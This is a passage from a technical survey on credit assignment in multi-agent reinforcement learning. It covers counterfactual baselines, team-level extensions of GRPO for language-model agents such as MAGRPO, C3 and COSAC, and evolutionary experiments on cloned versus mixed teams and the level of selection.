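Foerster and colleagues reported that the main obstacle to larger teams was exploration rather than the central critic. Measurements of the critic's errors suggest that both can be obstacles.

However, in their proof, Castellini and colleagues overlook a drawback of learning only the immediate reward. They argue that their subtraction, like COMA's, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This is true in a single-step game, but in a longer task the amount subtracted at later steps depends on the state at that time, which the agent's current action may have influenced. At each later step, the method subtracts the average reward over the agent's own policy, so with an accurate reward network the expected difference is zero, whatever the agent did earlier.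 On average, then, an action gets credit only for its immediate effect. Moghaddasi's one-step replays of the wildfire had a similar problem. The weakness is hard to see in the landmark game because the reward depends on how far each landmark is from the nearest agent, so a step in the right direction soon raises it. COMA's critic is harder to train because it predicts all future reward, but this also lets it give credit for delayed effects.

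### Counterfactual baselines in newer methods

Researchers have kept a separate baseline for each agent while changing how the advantage is estimated. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates each agent's advantage by extending a standard single-agent technique, which blends the rewards received over several steps with a critic's estimate of what follows. Its baseline again leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A version that reuses older experience limits how much data from outdated policies can affect the update.

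*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) applies the baseline to changes in the environment instead of to predicted reward. Its method, LEICA, was designed for teams whose opponents may behave differently after training. A network predicts how an agent's action will change things the team directly controls, such as its units' positions or the enemy's health. LEICA subtracts the average predicted change over the agent's possible actions. It then gives more weight to changes that are likely to affect the opponents' later behaviour or the team's prospects, and adds a small multiple of the result to the team reward. Unlike COMA, which holds the teammates' actual actions fixed, LEICA averages over their usual behaviour.

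Kim and colleagues tested LEICA in simulated battles modelled on StarCraft II, with 189 combinations of opponent strategy and starting distance. Across five battles and three sizes of training set, LEICA won 78.2% of the time against opponents from training and 59.5% against new ones, compared with 61.0% and 34.5% for MAPPO. They did not test COMA. They also removed parts of the method one at a time, in the version trained against ten opponent configurations, to find out which parts mattered.

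| Version | Wins against familiar opponents | Wins against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.0% | 56.5% |
| No extra reward | 59.4% | 28.1% |
| Extra reward without the counterfactual baseline | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| MAPPO | 53.7% | 19.7% |

The extra reward did more harm than good unless the program subtracted the baseline. One likely reason is that, without the baseline, an agent can collect reward just by being in situations where a lot changes no matter what it does. With the baseline, the extra reward averages zero over the agent's own policy in every situation, so it only favours some actions over others. The same property makes Dr.ReinforceR short-sighted, but LEICA also keeps the full team reward, so delayed effects still count.

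The extra reward is not aligned, since an agent can earn it for changes that do not help the team win. Kim and colleagues kept its weight at 0.03 and warn that it needs tuning for each environment. The opponents in the main tests followed fixed scripts. When the researchers replaced 40% of the team's actions with random ones, LEICA no longer had a significant advantage over MAPPO.

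## Measuring each language model's contribution by rerunning the conversation

COMA compares an agent's action with every other action the agent could have taken. This is impossible when the agent is a language model, because its action is usually a whole message and there are too many possible messages to list. A trainer has to sample a few alternative messages, then either predict how each would have turned out or rerun the conversation with it.

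Trainers of single language models already compare a group of attempts at the same task. In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, an attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The standard version, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also divides by the group's standard deviation. If three of four attempts score 1 and the other scores 0, the advantages before this division are 1/4 for each success and −3/4 for the failure. The group's average replaces the critic, so the trainer doesn't have to keep another large network in memory.

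### One score for the whole team

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extended GRPO to teams. In its method, MAGRPO, the team attempts each task several times. The program subtracts the average team score across those attempts from each attempt's score and gives every agent the difference as its advantage.

In one experiment, two small Qwen3 models summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and the other in detail, without seeing each other's work. The team reward depended on the lengths of the summaries, their shared vocabulary and their use of linking words. The pair trained with MAGRPO scored 94.5% on a normalised scale, against 23.2% for an untrained pair working the same way, mostly because it got the lengths right. Liu and colleagues argue that a joint reward lets agents specialise without a separate reward for each role. The experiment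 does not show that team reward works better than other reward rules, because it compared MAGRPO only with untrained methods.

This is the signal that gave every robot, including the blocker, +1/3 in the mixed round, and it gets noisier as the team grows. Long conversations have the same problem. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* points out, one critical message can turn a run of 1,500 steps from failure to success, yet uniform credit gives that message the same credit as a routine one.

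Conversations also diverge after the first turn. One attempt may contain a good plan and another a bad one, so the next agent answers a different prompt in each. *MAS-OPD* (2026) notes that ordinary GRPO compares these attempts as if the prompts were the same. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) instead compares messages that one agent wrote at the same turn in reply to the same text. Its method raised accuracy on planning tasks from a baseline of 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%. But it scores each message immediately and continues only from the best one, so it can miss effects that appear later.

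### Normalising each agent's scores separately

A single average for the whole team also adds noise when agents take part in different attempts. Suppose a team calls in a checker only for hard problems. The checker's attempts succeed 30% of the time, while the average across all agents is 60%. Subtracting 60% makes the checker's signal negative on average, whatever it writes. This does not bias the policy gradient, for the same reason that COMA's baseline does not, but the checker's average squared signal is 0.30, compared with 0.21 if the program subtracts the checker's own average.

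*Dr. MAS* (2026) therefore normalises each agent's scores with that agent's own mean and standard deviation. Training was unstable when all agents shared the same mean and standard deviation. Giving each agent its own value for either statistic helped, and doing so for both gave the most stable training and the best final performance. When all agents used one model, this method beat Stronger-MAS on three competition mathematics problem sets. When each agent had its own model, it led on two of the three.

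Separate normalisation cannot distinguish between agents that take part in all the same attempts. If all four robots act in every round and learn from team output, they have the same average, so the blocker still gets the same signal as the clearer.

### Going back to one message

A conversation is easier to restart partway through than a battle or a fire. If the transcript contains everything the agents read, a trainer can cut it off just before one message, insert a different one and let the team continue. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a training method called C3 on this idea in *The Trace Is the State*.

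The program first runs the team and records the transcript. At each turn, it samples several alternative messages from the agent that was speaking, all in reply to the same text. The later agents then finish the task from each alternative. Because their replies vary, the program repeats this step several times if there is enough compute. An alternative's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives, and the program uses this credit as the advantage when it updates the agent.

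In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, a Reasoner wrote a plan for a mathematics problem and an Actor wrote the solution. For each problem, the program sampled two plans and four solutions based on each plan. Suppose three solutions based on the first plan are correct, but only one based on the second is.

| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Credit for the plan | +1/2 | −1/2 |
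| Credit for each correct solution | +1/3 | +1 |
| Credit for each wrong solution | −1 | −1/3 |

If these were eight separate attempts under MAGRPO, both agents would get +1/2 for every correct solution and −1/2 for every wrong one. The better plan would lose credit whenever the Actor made a mistake, and the worse plan would gain credit from the Actor's one success. C3 separates the two agents' contributions. It also accounts for how the Actor responds to each plan, whereas COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed.

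Chen and colleagues trained both agents from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used eight runs per problem and repeated each method five times. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each message was limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (learned critic) | 69.3 | 3.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO (one score for the team) | 74.5 | 5.3 | 93.4 |
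| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 93.4 |

C3 had a large advantage on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and none on GSM8K, a set of easy school problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.26 points over the starting model, and MAPPO raised it by 1.17. MAGRPO became unstable late in training. The case for C3 is therefore strongest for short answers.

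Reruns can also be used to check a critic's predictions directly. Chen and colleagues estimated the value of alternative messages from 16 continuations each, then used these estimates as a reference for judging how well other methods ranked the same messages. C3's estimates from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29, and it remained below C3 even with four times as much data. Once trained, however, a critic needs no extra runs.

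### When the transcript is not enough

C3's credit is unbiased only if the transcript records everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory contents and decisions about who speaks next. The program can redraw a random element, such as a noisy tool result, though this adds variance. But if an agent has changed a website or database that the trainer cannot restore, the credit is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

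Old transcripts are even less informative without reruns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden coin toss decides which of two actions an agent takes, and the team always succeeds. The records never show what the other action would have done after the same toss, so the first action could be better or worse on average. No method can determine from these records whether the agent deserves positive or negative credit.

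### Cost and longer chains

Rerunning the conversation takes little computation when there are only two agents. Sampling two plans with four solutions each takes 10 messages, whereas eight separate attempts take 16. With the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. But for a chain of ten agents, sampling four alternatives at every turn and continuing each one four times takes 760 messages, as many as 76 ordinary runs.

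The noise in each credit does not depend directly on the number of agents. Suppose the program samples n alternatives and continues each one c times, and the final score has variance σ² for a given alternative. The alternative's own average contributes σ²/c, and the average of the others contributes σ²/(c(n − 1)), so the total is:

variance of the credit = σ²n / (c(n − 1))

For two plans with four solutions each and a success rate of one half, the standard deviation is 0.35. The credit of 1/2 in the example is only about 1.4 times as large, so it is weak evidence that the first plan is better. Training has to average over many such comparisons.

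The signal can shrink in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The first agent in the ten-agent chain was a "Reader" whose choice of words hardly affected the final answer. The true values of its messages had a variance of about 0.003, while the noise variance with four continuations was 0.049. Making the two variances equal would take about 65 continuations of each message. These measurements cover only the first turn, and agents later in the chain may be easier to evaluate.

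### Removing an agent instead of changing its message

A trainer can also compare the team's result with what it would have been without one agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Chen et al., 2026) does this for pairs in which one model thinks and the other solves the problem. The solver tries again without the thinker's message, and the change in score becomes the thinker's credit. A thinker therefore gets no credit for a good plan if the solver would have succeeded anyway. The method often improved the pair's reasoning, especially on MATH500, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

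This is a difference reward in which the default action is to send no message. Chen and colleagues prove that removing a message can bias the estimate of its value, because the later agents then read text they would not normally see. More runs do not reduce this error. The error is the same for every message the agent could have written at that turn, so it does not change how those messages rank. But it can differ between agents, which makes their credits hard to compare.

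*Who Deserves the Reward?* applies a similar rule to a planner that assigns subtasks to several workers. Its method, SHARP, adds weighted rewards for the team's answer, the agent's contribution and the agent's tool use, then normalises the sum separately for each agent. SHARP is named after the Shapley value, but it calculates a worker's contribution only as the team's score minus the score with that worker masked out. If two workers find the same essential fact, both contributions are therefore 0, as with a third carrier at the heavy token. The Shapley value would give each worker 1/2.

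The planner's contribution is proportional to the average of its workers' contributions, with negative values counted as 0, so a harmful worker lowers this part of the planner's reward no more than a useless one does. The share of harmful workers still fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. Across four sets of research questions, SHARP averaged 32.6%. MATPO, which also uses a planner and workers but gives them a shared reward, averaged 30.8%, and a single agent trained by GRPO averaged 27.9%. Most of SHARP's improvement over the single agent therefore did not require individual credit.

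Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose calculating the full Shapley value. For each subset of the team, of which a team of ten has 1,024, the program would rerun the conversation from the first turn taken by an agent outside it. A judge would then help divide each agent's share among its messages. They have not tested the proposal.

### Estimating contributions without new scores

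Every rerun also needs a final score, which may take a lot of time or computation if scoring involves a robot or another large model. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring each rerun by fitting a simple model to the scores the team has already received. The model assigns a number to each agent's action and assumes that these numbers add up to the team's score, as in value decomposition. *COSAC* then samples continuations from the current agents and uses the fitted numbers to estimate each continuation's score.

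In the four-robot game, this gives clearing a direct credit of 4/3 when robots act at random. Suppose instead that the robots act in turn, and the second robot copies the first with probability 1/2 and otherwise acts at random. If the first robot clears, the second robot's expected contribution rises by 2/3, so the first robot's total credit is 2. If the team's reward is not the sum of the individual contributions, the designer can add terms for pairs of actions, though the number of combinations grows quickly.

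Deshmukh and colleagues tested COSAC on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters each. The agents took turns answering multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset, and each saw the reasoning and answers of the agents before it. The team was rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, for the agents' individual correctness, or for an equal mix of both. In the table, the learning-curve score is the average team reward over all of training.

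| Reward | MAGRPO, learning curve | COSAC, learning curve | MAGRPO, final reward | COSAC, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Equal mixture | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC learned faster under all three rewards, but MAGRPO's final reward was slightly higher on average when agents were rewarded for individual correctness. The test used only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the agents initially disagreed on them and had room to improve. The standard errors of the final rewards were between about 0.03 and 0.05, so even the largest difference, 0.072 under the consensus reward, could be due to chance.

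In a second test, four agents wrote short programs. COSAC's learning-curve score was 0.948, compared with 0.867 for MAGRPO, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the difference. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs.

Simulated games with known rewards give clearer evidence about team size. MAGRPO learned slightly better than COSAC with two agents, but with ten agents MAGRPO's regret (the reward it lost while learning) was 0.125, compared with 0.102 for COSAC. This fits the earlier calculations, in which noise from teammates grew with team size.

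C3 did worse than MAGRPO in these games and in the science test, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' result. One reason is that Deshmukh and colleagues replayed the conversation separately for each agent, whereas in Chen and colleagues' two-agent experiment the same eight runs provided credit for both agents. Because the games allowed a fixed number of scores, the separate replays left C3 with fewer chances to update its policies. Which method is better may therefore depend on whether scoring or generating messages takes more resources.

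### What researchers and laboratories use

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* classified the rewards in 51 works up to May 2026. Fifteen combined several kinds of reward, ten used one shared reward and four used individual rewards. Designers set the weights by hand in every combination. C3 was the only method that estimated a counterfactual credit for each message. One researcher selected and classified the works, so the counts are only a rough guide to common practice. The same author's later survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, covers 56 core credit assignment methods for language models up to July 2026, four of them specifically for teams.

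The most detailed account from a laboratory is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI. The model it describes can create sub-agents and assign them tasks to run in parallel. During training, Moonshot updated only the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the tasks, and kept the sub-agents fixed. It did this partly to avoid the credit problem, since a correct final answer does not prove that every sub-agent did its job well. Fixing the sub-agents makes them part of the orchestrator's environment, but it also prevents them from learning to work together better.

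Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator for the quality of the final result and, temporarily, for two other things. One was creating sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. The other was subtasks that sub-agents completed, because rewarding their creation alone would have encouraged the orchestrator to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot gradually reduced both temporary rewards to zero.

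Moonshot also limited the steps on the longest path through the work rather than the total steps. If three sub-agents take 5, 5 and 20 steps, the parallel stage counts as 20 steps. Dividing the same work evenly would reduce this to 10, but adding a fourth sub-agent with nothing to do would save no time. On broad search tasks, the team was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and a combined measure of accuracy and completeness rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. This comparison shows the benefit of using a team but doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the sub-agents fixed. In a later test, *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer.

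OpenAI and Anthropic also offer products in which several agents work in parallel. According to the survey of reward types, neither company had disclosed as of May 2026 whether it used reinforcement learning to train the agents to coordinate.

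## Artificial evolution with the level of selection chosen by the designer

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, scores them on a task and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the better ones. Unlike most of the training methods described so far, it copies some policies and discards others. The designer sets the unit of selection by deciding whose score determines which programs are copied, and sets the relatedness of teammates by deciding which programs work together. Muir's hen experiment changed both at once, but experiments with simulated robots can vary them separately.

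In the four-robot game, an algorithm that copies the robots with the highest individual earnings favours blockers when teams are mixed. If each team instead consists of four copies of one program, each robot earns 3 in a team of clearers, 2 in a team of haulers and 0 in a team of blockers, so the same algorithm favours clearers.

### Cloned and mixed teams

*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) tested all four combinations of cloned or mixed teams with individual or team selection. Simulated robots pushed tokens to a strip along one wall of an arena 50 centimetres square. Each population had 100 teams of 10 robots, and a small neural network steered each robot. All 10 robots in a cloned team had identical networks, while teammates in a mixed team were no more alike than any two robots in the population.

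The algorithm chose parents with probability proportional to their scores. Under individual selection, it used each robot's own score. Under team selection, it picked a team by its total score and then, if the team was mixed, took one member at random. Each combination ran 20 times on each of three tasks, for 300 generations.

In the first task, the arena held six small tokens. A robot could move a small token alone and earned 1 point for doing so. The second task had four large tokens. Moving one took at least two robots and earned 1 point for every member of the team, including those that had not helped. The third task had both kinds of token.

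| Task | Cloned teams, either kind of selection | Mixed teams, individual selection | Mixed teams, team selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tokens | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Large tokens | Best | Lower | Lower |
| Both kinds | Best, favouring large tokens | Lower, favouring small tokens | Lower, favouring large tokens |

Mixed teams under individual selection did best with small tokens, apparently because each generation tested 1,000 different networks in mixed teams but only 100 in cloned teams. When Waibel and colleagues gave every method 100 networks and the same number of trials for each, this advantage disappeared, and team selection on mixed teams still did worst.

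Team selection favors a good robot less than individual selection does. Suppose the average robot collects half a token, so an average team of ten collects 5, and one robot in an otherwise average team collects 1.5. Under individual selection, that robot leaves three times as many copies as the average robot. Under team selection, its team's total rises from 5 to 6, so the robot leaves only 1.2 times as many copies as average, and so do its nine teammates, however badly they did. A good robot in a poor team also leaves fewer copies than it would under individual selection. Each team had ten trials, but always with the same members, so the luck of having good or bad teammates did not average out.

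*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in how many groups are used to score each strategy. In its simulation, people choose and instruct AI assistants, and less successful users imitate more successful ones. If the simulation scores each strategy in only a few groups, chance differences between the groups remain in the scores, and multilevel selection can act on them. If it uses many groups, these differences average out, and selection favours strategies that earn well with arbitrary partners.

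With large tokens, cloned teams scored up to 70% higher than mixed ones. Selecting individuals rather than teams made no difference in mixed teams, because all the members of a team had the same score. Waibel and colleagues then gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a large token, the same shares that two carriers of the heavy token in the warehouse get under the Shapley value. Once they also equalised the number of networks, mixed teams scored higher under individual selection than under team selection, but still lower than cloned teams. A likely reason is that a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners, which change every generation, while a clone works only with copies of itself.

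The third task created a conflict of interest between each robot and its team. A large token added 10 points to the team's total and a small one added 1, but a robot got 1 point for itself for moving either kind. It also got 1 point when two teammates moved a large token without its help. Under individual selection, robots in mixed teams therefore evolved to collect small tokens and leave most of the large ones.

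To check this explanation, the researchers gave points for large tokens only to their carriers for the first 300 generations, at 5 points each, and the robots evolved to favour large tokens. The researchers then gave 1 point to every team member instead. By generation 500, the robots favoured small tokens and the team's score had fallen significantly. Each large token was worth 10 points in total throughout, so only the distribution of the points had changed. The average robot also scored less, because selection had favoured robots that outscored their competitors even as everyone's scores fell.

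Cloned teams avoided this collapse. A clone that collects small tokens may outscore teammates that move large ones, but they all share the same network, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm copies. In terms of Price's equation, the within-group part is zero. Individual and team selection also gave equivalent results, because a team's chance of supplying a parent was the sum of its members' chances. A rule that copied only the top scorers could favour networks that produced one excellent robot and nine poor ones. The researchers tested such a rule by breeding from the best 30% and found no difference.

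Waibel and colleagues recommend cloned teams when a designer does not know how much cooperation a task needs. Their tasks did not require robots to specialise, and they did not test teams of partly related robots. Biologists have found that partly related groups can combine variety with cooperation.

### Selecting a shared reward function

Cloning gives every agent the same policy, but agents can also share only part of their design. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) built agents from two neural networks. A policy network chose actions and learned by policy gradient during the game. A much smaller reward network, which changed only through selection, took each player's recent rewards as input and added its output to the agent's own reward. It therefore determined how much the other players' results counted toward the agent's reward.

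Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played Clean Up or Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if the players pick too many in one place. An agent could also fine another, which took 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent imposing it. The algorithm copied policy networks according to the return of the individual agent that used them. In the main experiment, all five players in a game used the same reward network, and the algorithm copied reward networks according to the group's total return.

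Wang and colleagues compared this arrangement with giving each agent its own reward network, selected on that agent's return. They also tried matchmaking, which grouped cooperative agents together instead of forming groups at random. In Clean Up, the matchmaker ranked agents by how much they had cleaned. In Harvest, it treated agents that earned less than the average player as more cooperative.

| Reward network | How players were grouped | Clean Up | Harvest |
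|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | Total reward of 0 | Total reward of about 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | No improvement | No improvement |
| One per agent | At random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by all five players | At random | Very high | Very high |

The shared network also matched a hand-designed reward from earlier research that makes agents dislike inequality. When each agent has its own reward network, an agent with a selfish network can exploit agents with generous ones in the same game, so selection favours selfishness. Matchmaking reduces this exploitation by grouping agents by cooperativeness, much as sorting the eight robots into one group of clearers and one of blockers made clearing spread. A shared network prevents it, because all agents in a game have the same reward network.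 It is also easier to use than matchmaking, which needs a reliable measure of cooperativeness.

Wang and colleagues always selected shared reward networks on the group's return, so the sharing alone may explain their result. If all five players use the same network, ranking networks by the players' average individual return gives the same order as ranking them by total return. Selecting on either should therefore give the same result, as it did for Waibel's clones.

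Evolution also found different reward functions for the two games. In Clean Up, agents only needed to value one another's rewards. Harvest needed a more complex function, perhaps because an agent also had to react when others were picking too many apples. A designer who chooses a single mixing weight by hand would miss this difference. The agents, however, had exact information about one another's rewards, which agents in real systems rarely have.

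Wang and colleagues caution that their method does not match the standard form of multilevel selection, because policies keep moving between reward networks. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, also applied group selection to what members share, here their environment and the way they mutate, while individual selection continued among the members. Agents could take in resources in a way that benefited the group or redistribute existing resources, in which case one agent's gain was another's loss. The colonies avoided the tragedy of the commons and kept using both methods. But redistribution increased over the generations even though group selection did not directly reward it, so selection on a shared component does not necessarily end competition between members.

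### Judging a group by its weakest member

A group's total does not show how evenly its members share the results. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025), in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, gave all four members of a foraging group the same score, based on the average, largest or smallest amount of food the members held at the end. The agents moved around a 16-by-16 grid for 100 steps and could hand food to one another. The researchers evolved both cloned groups and groups of randomly chosen agents for 50,000 generations, and repeated each condition 40 times.

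Cloned groups scored on their average or their weakest member collected the most food, with no significant difference between the two. Members of cloned groups ended with nearly equal amounts under the weakest-member score and less equal amounts under the average score. Under the score for the largest amount, one agent ended with most of the food. Schossau and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained agents by Q-learning in a smaller version of the game, where one policy controlling all four agents did better than four separate policies.

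The experiment supports the claim that scoring the weakest member can make results more equal without reducing the total. It does not support the paper's broader conclusion that the weakest-member rule outperforms purely selfish strategies, because all three scores were shared by the whole group and no group's members were rewarded for their own food.

This rule can also discourage useful work. Suppose the four warehouse robots start out hauling and then switch one at a time to clearing.

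| Robots clearing | Team output | Earnings of the weakest member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 |

The first robot to switch raises team output by 1 but becomes the weakest member, and the shared reward falls from 2 to 0. The reward is therefore not aligned, and robots that learn separately can get stuck hauling. In a cloned team, one mutation can change all four robots at once, raising the reward directly from 2 to 3.

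### Separate populations and difference evaluations

In Waibel's mixed teams, teammates competed with each other to be copied. A designer can prevent this by keeping a separate population of candidate programs for each position in the team, so that a program competes only with others for the same position. Agogino and Tumer (2008) used this approach in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination* with simulated rovers that observed points of interest on a plane. Each rover had its own population of 10 neural networks. It used one network for 15 steps, scored it, and discarded the worst network in the population.

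An observation was worth the point's value divided by the squared distance to the rover, and only the closest rover's observation counted toward team output. Suppose a point is worth 100 and two rovers are 5 and 10 units away. The closer rover's observation is worth 100/25 = 4. Without it, the team would get 100/100 = 1 from the other rover, so the closer rover's difference reward is 3. Agogino and Tumer call this reward a difference evaluation when they use it as fitness. If both rovers were 5 units away, each would score 4 for its own observation, but both would get a difference evaluation of 0.

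With 30 rovers, selection on the difference evaluation produced better teams than selection on team output or on the rovers' individual scores. Rovers selected on individual scores crowded around the same valuable points, and in a changing environment their performance improved at first and then declined. Rovers selected on team output improved slowly because each rover's score depended heavily on the other 29. The advantage of the difference evaluation grew as Agogino and Tumer increased the team from 5 rovers to 70. With only 5, the rovers hardly interacted, and in the changing environment individual scores worked as well as team output.

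Agogino and Tumer report an advantage of up to 400% over selection on team output. This figure compares the two methods' improvements over rovers that moved at random, so the difference in total output was much smaller. In a world 75 units wide, the method worked almost as well when rovers could detect one another only within 4 units, because the calculation needs only the nearest other rover to each point. Selection on team output did better than selection on individual scores only when the detection range was more than 20 units.

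Separate populations remove one source of conflict, although individual scores can still be misaligned, as the crowding shows. The reduced conflict may help explain a result that seems to contradict Waibel's. In *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, Rollins and Schrum (2017) evolved three predators from separate populations to catch two prey that fled from the nearest predator. With simple neural networks, predators evolved under individual selection caught more prey than those evolved under team selection, although the task required them to work together. Individual scores depended partly on how close a predator got to the prey, which it can improve by itself and which often helps the team. With networks that could switch between two modes of behaviour, teams learned to hunt well under either kind of selection.

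Even with separate populations, a program's score depends on its partners. Colby and Tumer combined difference evaluations with a "hall of fame" that approximates the best possible partners, so that poor current partners would be less likely to make a good program fail.

### Shared parameters and relatedness

When all the agents use one neural network, a change to it affects every agent, just as a mutation affects every member of a cloned team, so sharing parameters resembles full relatedness. If the program scores the shared policy as a whole, the conclusion from cloned teams carries over, and individual and team scores favour the same policy. In the four-robot game, when all the robots use the same policy, each robot's expected earnings are:

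2 × probability of hauling + 3 × probability of clearing

The clearing term comes entirely from the robot's teammates, which clear with the same probability. Blocking contributes nothing because the 3 a robot gains by blocking equals its expected loss from its teammates' blocking.

Ordinary policy-gradient learning from individual reward instead adjusts the probability of a robot's action according to the reward that robot received, and treats its teammates' actions as part of the environment. Each robot's experience then favours blocking. Combining the four robots' updates in one network produces a policy that blocks, even though every robot would receive more reward if the shared policy cleared. Gao and Shi's team found an even stronger conflict in GRPO, although one model wrote all the answers.

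Sharing parameters is therefore not enough to remove the conflict. The learning rule also has to credit a policy with what its copies do for one another. Team reward does this, and so does a reward that counts the results of similar agents. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent an artificial genotype, a list of genes with no effect except on its reward:

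reward = own result + sum over the other agents of (similarity × their result)

Similarity is the share of positions at which two agents have the same gene. It plays the same role as g in the breeders' index, but it can differ for each pair of agents. Identical agents receive the team's total, and agents with no genes in common ignore each other's results. With genotypes of six genes, four robots that all match each other at three positions would learn to haul, since their similarity of 1/2 lies between the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3. They would need to match at five positions to learn to clear.

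Rosseau and colleagues trained 64 agents, one for each genotype of six genes with two variants each, to play prisoner's dilemmas with one another. An agent could recognise its opponent but could not see the opponent's genes. The agents learned to cooperate when similarity multiplied by the benefit exceeded the cost, as in Hamilton's rule, and always defected when they learned only from their own results. The rule was already built into the agents' reward, so the experiment tests whether they can learn to follow it and does not show that it emerges without such a reward.

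The similarity measure also differs from biological relatedness, which measures similarity relative to the population average. When each gene has two equally common variants, two unrelated agents match at half their genes on average. This reward would therefore make each agent value the other's result half as much as its own, even though their relatedness is zero.

### Changing a policy instead of copying it

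Schossau and colleagues point out that agents and policies do not replicate in reinforcement learning. A gradient method instead adjusts the policies it already has, but the mathematics of selection can still describe these changes. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a formula that covers both:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a set of traits or network parameters, f is the slope of performance with respect to them, b covers systematic influences such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. M determines how far each part of θ moves in response to the slope. In natural selection, M is the variation in the population, and a trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection. In gradient learning, the algorithm sets M and can estimate the slope for a single policy by comparing that policy's actions.

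Frank describes the formula as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot be used to determine which conclusions about populations apply to learning agents. One conclusion that does apply is that selection by individual success favours actions that harm others if the harm does not fall on the agent. This requires only that an agent repeat an action more often when it brings more reward. Clearers that learn from their own earnings will therefore become blockers, even if no blocker is copied.

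The biologists' reasons for thinking group selection is weak do not apply in the same way to learning robots, because a robot that blocks does not leave copies that displace its teammates. The designer also does not need groups that differ, stay separate or die out. Pooling payoffs did not favour clearing when the eight robots formed two identical groups. Robots that learn by following the gradient of the same pooled payoffs would still move towards clearing, because each can compare the rounds in which it cleared with those in which it did not.

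The biological reasoning becomes relevant again when a program also copies whole policies. Wang's agents learned by gradient, but the algorithm periodically replaced weaker policy networks with altered copies of stronger ones. These copies kept what the originals had learned, whereas animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Frank calls the two cases heritable and non-heritable learning. The reward networks were closer to genes, since they influenced what the policies learned but were not changed by that learning. Because the algorithm selected policies on individual return, the same conflict between individual and group could have developed among the policies without a suitable reward network.

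### Competing for a fixed number of places

A training program can give every agent a high reward at once, but in a population of fixed size, not every member can have more descendants. Waibel's algorithm always filled 1,000 places, so the number of descendants a robot could expect depended on its score relative to the other robots' scores, and doubling every score would have had no effect.

This can make harming others worthwhile even when it brings no direct benefit. For example, if a hauler tips over the other three robots' pallets, it lowers its own earnings by 0.5 and theirs by 1 each, so individual reward discourages it from doing so. But suppose the four haulers compete for four places in the next generation, and each robot's expected share is proportional to its earnings plus 4, as in the earlier example of selection. The robot that tips pallets then scores 5.5 and the others score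 5 each. Its expected share of the places rises from 25% to 5.5/20.5, or about 27%, so the behaviour spreads even though every robot earns less.

The effect of sabotage depends on which robots compete for the same places. If a second group of four haulers scoring 6 each competes with the first group for eight places, the average score is 5.56, so a robot with 5.5 leaves slightly fewer copies than average. Competition among many teams, as in Waibel's experiment, removes the advantage of this kind of sabotage, but it does not prevent free-riding, because free-riding does not rely on weakening competitors.

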